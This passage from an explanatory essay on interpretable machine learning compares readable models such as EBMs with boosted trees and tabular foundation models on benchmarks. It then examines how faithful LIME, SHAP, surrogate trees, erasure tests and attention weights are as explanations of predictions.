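| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 2,144 | 1,845 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1,561 | 1,688 | 1,571 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| Linear | 988 | 435 | 1,070 |

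The ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and on about 89% of datasets with numerical outcomes. TabPFN-3.5 would beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets.

Elo measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. The benchmark also records, for each dataset, how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's. Averages across datasets suggest that CatBoost's error is about 4% lower than the EBM's when predicting categories and 7% lower when predicting numbers, and that TabPFN-3.5's is about 14% lower for both. These estimates are rough because averages of percentages do not combine exactly. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.85, a 4% reduction in error would mean an AUC of about 0.856, and a 14% reduction would mean 0.871. So the typical gap to boosted trees is close to the margin that the heart study treated as negligible, while the gap to the newest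 foundation models is several times larger.

A tabular foundation model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on a very large number of tables, most of them artificial. It learns a general method for predicting one column from the rest. To use it, a lender supplies its past loans and the new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. The prediction can depend on every past loan in the table, through many layers of computation, so there is no small set of rules or curves to read.

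These models have widened the gap. On TabArena, the best method for each dataset had on average 14.4% less error than the EBM in June 2025 and 20.6% less in October 2026. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models led mainly on small datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 a version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on both small and medium-sized datasets. The heart study used TabPFN v2 and the first TabICL. Newer versions have since overtaken both, but there may be little left to gain on that task.

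The leaderboard has no entry for a single decision tree, but other results suggest that one would rank low. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared six models on small datasets with numerical outcomes, and the decision tree had the worst average rank, 4.78. In Koike's tests, CART's AUC on the three yes-or-no tasks was between 0.66 and 0.75, while the EBM's was between 0.83 and 0.93. Both studies used ordinary greedy trees, and Koike's probably fitted noise because they had no size limit. None of these comparisons includes both optimal trees and boosted ensembles. The one- or two-point gain from a better search would close only a small part of a gap as large as Koike's.

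The EBM's entry may slightly overstate how accurate a readable model can be, because it averages several EBMs. The average of EBMs that predict a number is another EBM, though with more feature pairs to read, but an average of probabilities no longer equals one sum of curves on the log-odds scale. With tuning but without the final averaging step, the EBM has a rating of 1,220 and CatBoost has 1,389.

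### Data that go with a gap

The clearest pattern on TabArena is that the EBM falls further behind on numerical outcomes. One possible reason is that a category contains less information than a number, so small differences between models often don't change the predicted category. Label noise shrinks the differences further, as in the diagonal example. But the evidence is limited, because only 13 of the datasets have numerical outcomes, and the confidence interval for the EBM's rating on them extends about 190 points below the estimate.

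Strong interactions are another sign, and analysts can check for them before giving up on a readable model. If adding pair terms makes an EBM much more accurate, as it did on the bicycle rentals, interactions among three or more features may matter too. If pair terms add nothing and logistic regression is almost as accurate as boosting, as in the heart study, there is little additional structure for a complex model to capture.

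An average can also hide the datasets on which a readable model is the best choice. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that leaderboards obscure strengths of this kind. In TabArena's 2025 results, a version of the EBM scored best on two of the 51 datasets, although its overall rating was below those of most boosted trees and neural networks. Someone with a particular dataset can train both kinds of model and compare them.

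### How the design of a study changes the gap

Tuning alone can make a gap appear or disappear. These are the October 2026 ratings for four methods at three levels of effort.

| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 | 1,254 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |

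A researcher who compared an EBM with LightGBM would find no gap at default settings but a difference of about 150 points after tuning both. Against CatBoost, the gap would appear at default settings too. Researchers can also exaggerate the gap by spending weeks tuning a new black box and running the readable model only once. Erickson and colleagues found that choosing settings with a single held-out sample instead of cross-validation made every model look much weaker and favoured models that already average several versions of themselves, as EBMs do.

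Leakage is another source of error, and occurs when the features include information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. In the heart study, the full survey data included whether a doctor had ever diagnosed heart disease and whether the person had had a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. With these two features, every model had an AUC of about 0.89, the figure that earlier studies had reported. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, 11 times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models. Comparing a black box from a study with leakage to an EBM from a study without it would therefore show a large gap unrelated to the type of model. Within the heart study, leakage slightly narrowed the gaps between models, since the two features made the task easy for all of them.

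The choice of datasets can matter just as much. Erickson and colleagues rejected more than 1,000 datasets, for example because they were duplicates, were too small, came from images, contained leaks, or did not represent a real prediction task. Image data would favour neural networks for reasons that do not apply to loan records. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in a 2023 benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues met Erickson and colleagues' criteria. Billa and colleagues removed artificial datasets because many come from exact physics equations, which would favour any method that searches for equations.

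Two recent results show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of data and settings. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the readable model, the EBM, ranked ahead of XGBoost, with an average rank of 2.26 against 3.30. On TabArena's numerical outcomes, XGBoost led EBMs by almost 300 Elo points. Jia and colleagues used only datasets with fewer than 2,000 records and 10 features, and had a foundation model choose the EBM's interactions. TabArena includes much larger datasets and tunes XGBoost extensively. Both results may be right for the data they cover.

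Most of these benchmarks also split records at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Some of the 142 datasets in BeyondArena, a newer suite, require models to predict later records from earlier ones or generalise to new groups, but Cheng and colleagues list 41 methods for it and none is an EBM. TabArena also uses each dataset's features as they are. If readable models help people find errors and build better features, as Rudin reported from work on New York's electrical grid, a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure that benefit.

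### Making foundation models readable

Several projects in 2026 tried to transfer some of the accuracy of foundation models to readable models. Jia and colleagues use the foundation model only during training. Their method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to the data and hides different combinations of features to find which features jointly affect its predictions. It counts how often each combination matters across the records, and an EBM then uses the most frequent combinations as its interaction terms. In tests with one to eight interactions, TabDistill ranked 3.52 on average among nine selection methods for numerical outcomes, compared with 4.64 for FAST. The final model is an ordinary sum that can be inspected without TabPFN, but it may include terms with three features, which are harder to draw than pairs.

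Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, keep the foundation model in use and build a separate linear rule for each case:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the outcome of every past loan without seeing that loan's own label, and the method fits one linear model to these predictions.
2. For a new applicant, the method finds the past loans that TabICLv2 represents most similarly inside its network.
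3. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one made on those loans.
4. It adds the coefficients of the two models and uses the combined rule to make the prediction.

Each feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, and the contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the score. In 386 classification tests, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

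The explanation is narrower than an EBM's. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the final sum but not why the network treated certain past loans as similar or how that choice affected the coefficients. Two applicants with the same debts can receive different penalties for them, and neither could learn why from her letter. ShapPFN, another method that Eisenberg and colleagues discuss, also adds up one contribution per feature, but a transformer computes each contribution. With an EBM, the lender can publish every curve in advance, and all applicants with the same debts get the same number from the debts curve.

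## Explanations fitted to a finished model and tests of their faithfulness

Post-hoc methods do not change a black-box model's accuracy, but their explanations can be unfaithful. One approach trains a readable decision tree to imitate the whole model. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, explain one prediction at a time.

### A tree that imitates a network

A surrogate is a readable model that learns from another model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, a program that builds a surrogate tree for a neural network. An ordinary tree learner has few records left by the time it reaches the lower splits. TREPAN avoids this shortage by making up new records and asking the network to label them:

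1. The network labels the training records, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. At each node, TREPAN generates extra records that pass the tests leading there, until it has at least 1,000. It draws each feature separately from the values in the training data.
3. It finds the best single question, as C4.5 would, and then tries to extend it into a rule of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
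4. It expands the node where the imitation has most to gain, which it measures by multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A node with 10% of the cases and 30% disagreement scores 0.03, so it comes before a node with 40% of the cases and 5% disagreement, which scores 0.02.
5. It stops at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments, or when almost all the cases at every remaining node get the same label.

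Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on held-out data from four tasks.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

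The surrogates predicted the true outcomes better than trees trained on the true labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN used an average of 10 questions and C4.5 used 155, though TREPAN's questions could contain several conditions.

Fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same prediction, limits how far their accuracies can differ. Suppose a lender's network classifies 90 of 100 applicants correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 92. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 8. The surrogate's accuracy can therefore range from 82%, if the network is right on all 8, to 98%, if the network is wrong on all 8.

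However accurate the tree is, 8 people in 100 get an explanation of a decision that the lender did not make. A tree and the model it explains can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many cases. On the promoter data, the tree's accuracy was three percentage points below the network's, but the two disagreed on one sequence in seven.

A high fidelity score can also be uninformative. If the network approves 92% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone has a fidelity of 92% but cannot explain any refusal. The lender would need to measure fidelity among the refused applicants. Even where the two models agree, they may rely on different information, as in the dispute over race and COMPAS.

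### Using the imitation instead of the network

A lender can avoid unfaithful explanations by letting the surrogate make the decisions, but those decisions will be less accurate. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each internal node of their tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree's output is the set held by the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

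The tree's training labels combined the true digit with the network's probabilities. If the network gives an image of a 3 some chance of being an 8, the tree gets more information about the image than the label "3" alone would provide.

| Model | Test accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Soft tree of depth 8, true labels only | 94.45% |
| Soft tree of depth 8, network's probabilities added | 96.76% |
| Neural network | 99.21% |

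Imitating the network closed about half of the gap, but the resulting tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a task of recognising letters from numerical measurements, imitation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks it learned from reached 95.9%. The digit trees are also harder to read than the lending tree, because a path of eight questions involves eight sets of weights, each covering every pixel. Some sets form recognisable shapes when printed as images. One that separates 3s from 8s detects ink in the two places where an 8 closes the loops that a 3 leaves open.

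These trees learned only from the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal values, and proves that the algorithm can extract a decision tree in polynomial time if the network already encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form.

### LIME

A network too complex for any small tree to approximate may still behave simply on inputs similar to one applicant's record. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of that record and runs the network on them to get scores. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

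The result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. Suppose the network's predicted risk jumps from 20% to 60% when debts pass 40% of income, and the applicant's debts are at 45%. If the copies' debts range from 43% to 47%, they all score 60%, and LIME gives debts a weight of zero. If their debts are spread evenly from 30% to 60% and the copies are weighted equally, the best-fitting line rises by about 1.8 points of risk for each percentage point of debts. According to that line, reducing her debts to 39% would lower her risk by about 11 points, but the network's prediction would fall by 40.

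Frosst and Hinton identify two limitations of LIME. It needs a new model for every region of interest, and each model describes changes in the network's behaviour only linearly.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among its players. It is by far the most widely used explanation method in science, according to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. With d features, the share of feature i is

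φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The value v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, the formula averages the change in v when a feature is added first and the change when it is added second.

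Suppose a network predicts a 10% risk for people with neither high debts nor a missed payment, 30% with high debts alone, 20% with a missed payment alone, and 60% with both. Half of the past applicants had both problems and half had neither, so the average predicted risk is 35%. The applicant has both problems.

To find v for debts alone, SHAP must fill in values for missed payments. The interventional version, which is more common, draws them from all past applicants, whatever their debts. The observational version draws them only from those with high debts, all of whom had missed a payment.

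| Known features | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Debts | 45% | 60% |
| Missed payment | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the interventional version, debts add 10 points if they come first (45 − 35) and 20 if they come second (60 − 40), so their share is 15. The missed payment's share is 10. In the observational version, each has a share of 12.5. In both versions, the shares add up to 25, the difference between her risk and the average.

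Neither version is reliable when features are correlated. The observational shares would still be 12.5 each if the network ignored missed payments and gave everyone with high debts a risk of 60% and everyone else 10%. The interventional version would give missed payments no share in that case, but it relies on the network's predictions for people with only one of the two problems, and no such person was in the data. If the network predicted 20% for high debts alone and 30% for a missed payment alone, instead of 30% and 20%, the shares would be 10 for debts and 15 for the missed payment. The main reason in the letter would change, even though the predictions for all real applicants would be the same.

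The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so most users rely on an approximation called KernelSHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues knew of no proven limit on its error.

### How often methods disagree

Researchers can check an importance score by comparing its ranking of features with another score's ranking, often using Kendall's rank correlation. This measure counts the pairs of features that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Two rankings of four features that differ only by swapping two neighbours agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

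*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, versions of SHAP and two methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. The average correlation between methods across five language tasks was 0.27. It was 0.43 for an older type of network and 0.11 for a small transformer.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement. Most named different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs, as when one method counts a bankruptcy towards a refusal and another counts it against. Of the 25, 21 had often met such conflicts in their work. The researchers turned these answers into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods:

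- On a network that used seven features to predict COMPAS risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- On news articles, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words usually had the same rank in two explanations.
- On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

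In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Later papers argue that many of these conflicts are not errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a gradient and a SHAP value measure different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to match. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference data and fill in missing features in the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods hide features and count interactions. The SHAP example supports this view, since its two versions gave different shares even though the arithmetic was correct in both. However, knowing why two methods disagree does not settle which reason a lender should put in the letter.

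Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement between explanation methods. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely and colleagues show a film review in which most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average correlation was 0.01 because the measure counts every difference in how the methods order unimportant words. They add that several different rankings may be equally faithful to one model.

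Agreement between methods does not establish that an explanation is right, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, which would remove disagreement as a warning sign without showing that either explanation is faithful. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong, and that a single method can give conflicting explanations when only its settings change.

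Some disagreement comes from the models being explained. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 76.8% of the pairs of models that made the same prediction for a case differed in their three most important features. Both explanations could be faithful, as with the near-optimal trees described earlier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when one feature nearly determines another, as with debts and monthly repayments in the earlier example. A ranking that is faithful to each good model must change from model to model. Tying the two features keeps the ranking stable but makes it incomplete.

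### Erasure tests

An erasure test checks an explanation against the model itself. It removes the inputs that the explanation calls important and measures how far the prediction moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven language tasks, defined two scores that many later studies use:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

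Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower p substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave p close to its original value. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.60 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.18. If it is 0.72 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.06. For methods that rank every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores after removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

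| Importance score | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Fact checking, comprehensiveness | Fact checking, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME did best on both tasks, but it learns its scores from copies of the text with words missing, so a test that deletes words may favour it. On fact checking, the gradient did better than random scores on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency.

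Erasure can miss a real cause. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that outputs "yes" if either of two conditions holds. If a lender refuses anyone with high debts or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, removing either one alone does not change the decision. An explanation based only on her debts therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, although her debts were enough for the refusal.

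The opposite mistake is also possible. A text with half its words deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange, whatever the deleted words meant. One remedy is to retrain the model on data without the supposedly important features and see whether its accuracy falls. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the retrained model may reach the same accuracy with other features, which would make the features the original model relied on look irrelevant. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead adjusts the model to inputs with missing parts before testing it. But the adjusted model is no longer quite the one people use, as Basu and Chakraborty (2026) note in *ICE*.

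Basu and Chakraborty kept the model unchanged and compared two ways of removing words, deleting them and replacing them with words from other texts. They compared every explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is how often its words preserve the prediction better than random ones do. They tested seven language models on four tasks. For explanations based on attention weights, changing the removal method moved the win rate across 55%, their minimum for evidence of faithfulness, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In the most extreme case, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement.

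Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, so their explanations did worse than random words. Gradients produced 14 of the 18, often because they gave the most importance to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. The raw ERASER scores can hide such failures, because deleting almost any words lowers the probability.

Tests on images have similar problems. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six methods depended on the value used to replace erased pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often do not reliably distinguish real importance maps from random ones. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, can outscore leading methods.

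Comparing erasure scores between models adds another source of error. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. A score of 0.3 may be close to the maximum for one network and poor for another, so the paper rescales each score to the range possible for its model.

### Models with a known cause

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model uses by adding the predictive feature themselves. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then altered every photograph that had a particular label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network that predicts the new labels well must be using the alteration.

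Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. A faithful map should put nearly all its importance on the altered area. SHAP did best of five methods, putting an average of 69% there. A random map would have scored about 40%, because the altered area covered 40% of the image on average.

These tests depend on the network using the planted cause. Without the random labels, it might use the birds instead. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes images in which objects at both the centre and the edge determined the label. A network learned to classify the training images with 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of that network would ignore the centre, and the test would wrongly give it a lower score.

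*XAI-Units* (2025) removes this uncertainty by using handmade models whose workings are known exactly. But a method that works on small handmade networks may not work on trained ones, and *AttributionLab* warns that relying only on designed networks could bias the results.

When researchers know what caused a model's output, they can also test the faithfulness metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such pairs by editing facts inside language models, so that researchers know which of two written explanations matches the edited model. *F-Fidelity* uses a simpler check that degrades an explanation method by increasing amounts and tests whether a metric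 ranks the versions in the right order. Its own metric did so more reliably than earlier ones on images, text and time series.

### The impossibility theorem

The applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would lower her predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that inferring that it would from a positive SHAP value for debts can be no better than guessing.

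Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own curve would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

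A single curve is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose the curve for debts adds 30 points of risk at the applicant's level and 20 points on average. Any complete and linear method must then give debts a score of +10. Near her level, the curve could be rising, flat or falling. Changing its slope there would slightly alter the average, but a small adjustment elsewhere would restore it. The score is +10 in all three cases, so she can't tell from it whether to pay off debt.

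The theorem concerns any rule for deciding between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling risk, from the score alone. Its specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance among models with the second. Under two assumptions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. This result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

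The bound describes the worst case, which trained networks might not reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores showed which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests were probably harder because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely affects a prediction much.

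Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the common practice of discarding a feature if the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset is small. They constructed a model in which one feature clearly mattered but had a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data. The model's answers for unrealistic combinations of features, like the imaginary applicants with only one problem, masked this dependence. Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values brings such combinations into the average. The researchers proved that a small average then means the feature has little effect, even if KernelSHAP computes the values inaccurately. This result helps a developer simplify a model, but it doesn't tell an applicant what to change.

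To answer her question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The lender can change her debts to 39% of income, keep everything else the same and check the new prediction. Finding out whether any change within a range matters takes more queries. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, and the aim is to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five random queries would have about a 92% chance of detecting it for one feature. For ten features that may act together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

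## What attention weights compute and how they were tested as explanations

Post-hoc methods estimate from the outside which inputs a network relied on. Attention seems to make such estimates unnecessary because the network computes a weight for every word as it makes its prediction. Researchers introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and others soon displayed the weights as heat maps, with the darkest shading on the words that supposedly decided the prediction. In 2019, several groups tested whether these maps were faithful but disagreed about what the tests proved.

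### From scores to a prediction

Most of the tests used networks that classify a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. Such a network makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. An encoder combines each word's vector with information from the surrounding words. The result for word t is its hidden state, hₜ.
3. A scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector q and gives it a score sₜ. When the task is to answer a question about the text, q represents the question. In plain classification, q is usually the same for every text, and the network learns it in training. One common scoring function is sₜ = hₜ · q / √m, where m is the number of entries in each vector. Another, called additive attention, uses a small neural network.
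4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ), where the sum covers all the words. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
5. The network computes the weighted average c = Σ αₜhₜ, and a final layer turns it into a probability, p = σ(θ · c). Here θ is a learned vector, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the review is "It drags badly" and the three words have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a heat map would shade "It" the darkest.

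The weights apply to hidden states, not to words. In 2019 the encoder was usually a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time in both directions and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The hidden state for "It" can therefore contain information about "drags", and a large weight on that state may have little to do with the word "It".

### A large weight can contribute little

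A word adds its weight times its vector to the average, so its contribution also depends on how long the vector is.

| Word | Attention weight | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| drags | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| badly | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the word with the largest attention weight can contribute the least in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on a marker that separates two passages, but that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about a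 fifth of their average, so the weights are most misleading for markers and punctuation. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, but its weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was, so the weights alone don't show that BERT discounts words such as "the".

The same researchers trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to work out which German word corresponded to each English one. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%. Choosing the word with the largest product of weight and length reduced it to 25.0%. Two programs designed for the task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Including length brought the word pairs closer to a human translator's, but this doesn't prove that the network used those pairs.

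Length ignores direction, which matters because the final layer may treat a vector as evidence for either class or disregard it. For the simple network above, the exact contributions follow from the formula:

θ · c = Σ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

Each contribution is the attention weight times the score that the final layer would give that hidden state alone. Suppose the final layer scores "It" at +0.1, "drags" at −2 and "badly" at −1. The total is 0.07 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.43, which gives a 39% chance that the review is positive. The heat map would highlight "It", even though that word pushed slightly towards a positive verdict. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show which class a word supports.

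Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention weights with post-hoc explanations of a network that has one attention layer. They derived an exact formula for the gradient and an approximate one for LIME. Both formulas include the attention weight and the parameters of the final layer, which the attention weight alone leaves out. LIME's score for a word is roughly 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and that of the blank token that replaces it. If a word's vector has no effect on the final layer's output, the word's attention weight doesn't affect its LIME score, however large the weight is. In one example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text, but none of the other methods did.

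### What a weak correlation proves

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained networks on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital notes and question-answering tasks. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. The two measures they used were the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in output when they left the word out. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight. They also trained simple averaging models, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

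| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Word left out, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia (Anemia) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The first four rows cover one of the two classes in each task, and the results for the other class were similar.

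A low correlation does not show which of the two rankings is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the truth about a model, and Neely and colleagues, who found the low correlations between post-hoc methods described earlier, rejected agreement between methods as a test of faithfulness. Irrelevant words are also ranked in an arbitrary order, which lowers the correlation. But this noise should affect every comparison, and the gradient and leave-one-out rankings still correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

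The high correlations in the averaging models are also weaker evidence than they seem. In such a model, with the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for a word equals its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word's vector and the later layers. Rankings by gradient and by attention weight would therefore tend to agree even if the weights were a poor guide to a word's contribution. The contrast between the two kinds of model supports the narrower conclusion that a recurrent encoder weakens the link between an attention weight and the word at that position. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed much of the rest of the study in *Attention is not not Explanation* but found this part convincing.

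### Changing the weights and keeping the output

In the other half of their study, Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights of trained networks. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In a scathing film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network gave the review a 1% chance of being positive either way. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either set of weights as the reason is misleading. In most datasets, the search found very different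 weights for many of the texts. The main exception was Diabetes, a task in which a few words in a hospital note almost settle whether the patient has the disease. When the network had classified a note as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because the component that computes them is trained together with all the others. Editing the weights directly, one text at a time, produces combinations that no trained network has been shown to produce. The search for alternative weights also has a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

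They therefore trained complete rival networks. The training objective rewarded a rival for matching the original's predictions and for using different weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

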